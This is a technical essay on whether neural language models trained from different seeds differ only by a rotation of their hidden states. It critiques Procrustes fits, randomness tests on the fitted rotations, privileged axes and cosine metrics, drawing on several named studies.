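A Procrustes fit can produce near-perfect agreement between sets with nothing in common. Take 100 random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions, take another 100, and pair them arbitrarily. Within each set, the vectors are nearly perpendicular. A rotation can carry any set of perpendicular unit vectors exactly onto any other set of the same size, so here it can almost do so. For n pairs in d dimensions, with n no larger than d, the mean cosine after the best rotation is about

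1 − n/(4d)

which is 0.994 for n = 100. The fit knows nothing about a 101st pair, however, and that pair's cosine after the same rotation will average 0.

When n is much larger than d, the mean cosine falls to about 0.85√(d/n). The table gives calculated values for unrelated random vectors in 4,096 dimensions:

| Pairs in the fit | Mean cosine, fitted pairs | Mean cosine, new pairs |
|---|---|---|
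| 100 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 4,096 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 65,536 | 0.21 | 0 |

Comparisons that align the concept vectors of two models usually fall in the first or second row. With 171 emotion vectors in 4,096 dimensions, an unconstrained rotation would make any two models look almost identical.

McCann's fits are much less vulnerable to overfitting. The fit for the small transformer used 1,024 sequences of at most 64 tokens. The Pythia fit used 256 passages of 256 tokens, or 65,536 states in 512 dimensions. With that many states, fitting a rotation between unrelated random states would give a mean cosine of only 0.075. Neighbouring tokens resemble one another, so the effective number of states is smaller, but ordinary overfitting probably explains little of the result. However, McCann does not describe testing the rotation on held-out text. Fitting it on half of the passages and scoring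 it on the other half would take almost no extra work.

### Does the fitted rotation look random?

McCann claims that the rotations are indistinguishable from uniform random ones. The main evidence is the distance between R and the identity matrix I, which leaves everything in place:

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

The trace, tr(R), is the sum of the cosines between each axis and its rotated copy. For a random rotation it is close to 0, so in 512 dimensions the distance is close to √1,024 = 32. McCann measured an average of 31.99.

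However, any rotation with a trace of zero is exactly 32 from the identity, including one that turns every pair of coordinates by 90 degrees, which is not random. McCann therefore also compared the eigenvalues of R, which describe the angles through which it turns different planes, with those of random rotations. The two distributions were almost identical, with p = 1.000. But a cyclic shift, which moves every coordinate one place along, also spreads its angles evenly around the circle. McCann measured the distance from R to the nearest permutation, which showed that R is not close to a shift of the original coordinates. The eigenvalues can't rule out a shift along other axes, because they don't depend on the choice of axes.

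The p value adds no reassurance, because the test assumes independent observations and the eigenvalues of a rotation are spaced more evenly than independent draws. Independent draws would typically give a gap of about 0.013 between the two distributions, about five times the 0.0027 that McCann found.

A fitted rotation can also look random because the data barely constrain much of it. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) studied 12-layer models with 768 dimensions and found that the hidden states in the first half of the network used only about 24 effective dimensions. In the remaining directions, a Procrustes fit has little variance to match, so noise may largely determine the result. Those directions barely affect explained variance, but each counts as much as any other in the distance and the eigenvalues.

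The distance is more informative when it is clearly below √(2d). McCann fitted a rotation between an early and a late checkpoint of one Pythia model and found a distance of 16.81, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.72 between an axis and its rotated copy. The two checkpoints therefore share much of the same orientation. But the late checkpoint's autoencoder had an explained variance of −0.86 on the early checkpoint's states before the rotation and 0.73 after it. McCann tested only one pair of checkpoints at one layer, and warns against relying on the result.

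### Tests on vectors that the rotation has not seen

To find out how directions for concepts move from one layer to the next within a model, Oskin fitted rotations to ordinary hidden states, about 250,000 for each rotation, and then applied them to the concept directions. The rotations predicted the directions' positions in the next layer with an R² of 0.93. Leaving the directions unchanged gave 0.76, so rotation explains about 70 per cent of the remaining error. The concept directions played no part in the fit, so overfitting can't explain the gain.

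Oskin aligned two models from different seeds by their output layers, which matched with an R² of 0.81. After this alignment, the models' concept directions were still about 90 degrees apart at every layer, as far apart as random directions. By comparison, two measurements of the same model differed by only about 20 degrees.

This is evidence against the simplest form of McCann's hypothesis. Each layer adds its contribution to a running sum, so if two models differed only in their choice of axes, a single rotation would relate them at every layer and at the output. McCann fitted a separate rotation at each of seven positions. Fitting R at one layer and applying it at the others would be a much harder test and wouldn't require new models. Oskin's result covers only two models, and their design differed from Pythia's, so Pythia might do better.

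Steering vectors would provide another test. McCann built three difference-of-means vectors in one Pythia model, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, and added them to other models without rotating them. They changed the output probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original model. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the measure has no sign, so it can't show that an effect reversed. A random rotation would make a vector nearly perpendicular to the correct one, not opposite to it. The informative experiment would rotate the vector first and check whether it then has its original effect. The forum post lists better transfer after rotation as a prediction.

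The strictest test would pass the rotated states of one model through the remaining layers of the other. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, shows that similar geometry isn't enough. Han damaged a language model and trained its hidden states to resemble the original's until their similarity by CKA, which ignores rotations, was about 0.99. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was still 100 to 10,000 times the original's. Training on the original's output probabilities restored the model's predictions without bringing the hidden states any closer.

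### When individual coordinates have meaning

A rotation leaves a network's output unchanged only if the rest of the network can compensate for it. Inside a feed-forward layer, the rest of the network can't, because the activation function treats each coordinate separately. For example, a ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves alone, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The neuron axes are therefore privileged, meaning that we can reorder or rescale the neurons but can't mix them freely. The same is true of the features in a sparse autoencoder.

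The residual stream is different because layers read from it and write to it through linear maps, which can absorb a rotation. The exception is the normalisation between the stream and each layer. Plain RMSNorm divides a state by the root mean square of its coordinates. This depends only on the state's length, so rotating the state before or after normalisation gives the same result. Most models then multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain. According to Han, the results still match exactly only if the rotation never mixes coordinates with different gains. Otherwise, the error depends on how much the gains vary. McCann avoids this error in the small transformer by moving the gains into the next layer's weights before comparing models.

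The optimiser can also favour the original axes. Adam, the usual training algorithm, divides each coordinate's update by the typical size of that coordinate's gradient. If the gradient is (3, 0.1), Adam's first step moves equally far along both axes. On axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (2.05, 2.19), and Adam again moves equally far along both, but in the original coordinates this step runs entirely along the first axis. Ordinary gradient descent would take the same step on either set of axes. Oskin notes that earlier work attributes the privileged axes in the residual streams of trained models to Adam. The rogue dimensions are a sign of such axes.

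The output layer provides a different kind of reference, with one direction for each token. If the hidden states are rotated and the weights are adjusted to compensate, these directions rotate too. The angle between a hidden state and a token's output vector therefore stays the same, although the value of a single coordinate, such as coordinate 300, can change.

There is also good evidence that models don't need any particular axes. Oskin inserted fixed rotations halfway through the network before training. In 25 runs with 13 different rotations, accuracy on a word-prediction test was 0.23 to 0.29, compared with 0.25 to 0.27 for ordinary models. In another experiment, Oskin chose a random basis and added a training penalty for correlations between coordinates on those axes. Seven of eight models trained successfully and largely adopted the basis, and their perplexity was 19.5 instead of 19.1.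 (Both experiments left out runs that failed to train.)

McCann's fitted rotations support the same conclusion. They would have been close to permutations if the original axes had served the same purposes in every model, perhaps in a different order. They were only about 7 per cent closer to the nearest permutation than to the identity, as a random matrix would be.

These findings are compatible because training can give some coordinates unusual properties in one model even though another set of axes would have worked as well. A claim about "dimension 1,512" may therefore be true of a particular model, but there is no reason to expect it to hold for the same architecture trained from another seed.

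### Which cosine?

Physicists call a choice that affects the description of a system but not its behaviour a gauge freedom. Cain applies the term to hidden states, and argues that the freedom includes every invertible linear map, not just rotations. If D is such a map, the cosine after applying it is

cos_G(u, v) = uᵀGv / √(uᵀGu · vᵀGv), where G = DᵀD

The metric G determines how we measure lengths and angles. The ordinary cosine uses G = I, and so does the cosine after any rotation R, because RᵀR = I. Whitening changes angles because it uses G = Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix.

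In one of Cain's image classifiers, which recognises handwritten digits, an invertible map changed the cosine between two states by 0.13 on average. The overlap between each state's ten nearest neighbours before and after was 0.72, where overlap is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists combined. About eight of the ten therefore stayed the same, so fewer changed than the roughly 28 per cent Cain describes.

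This argument applies less fully to transformers. RMSNorm divides by the ordinary length of a state, so stretching some directions more than others changes the next layer's input in a way that adjusting that layer's weights can't fully undo. Han therefore allows only changes of basis that rotate or uniformly rescale the states. This is a reason to prefer the ordinary cosine within a model, but it doesn't show that the cosine between two concept vectors measures how similar the concepts are.

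It is also a reason to expect trained models to differ by rotations rather than by more general maps, but McCann's data don't yet show this. McCann concludes that the best map between two models is "not merely affine but *orthogonal*", meaning a rotation, but the procedure could only return a rotation. A researcher could test the claim by fitting an unrestricted linear map to the same states and comparing the two maps on new text. At 512 dimensions, the unrestricted map has 262,144 weights, about twice as many free parameters as a rotation, so it will always fit the training text at least as well. If it were also clearly more accurate on the new text, the models would differ by more than a rotation.
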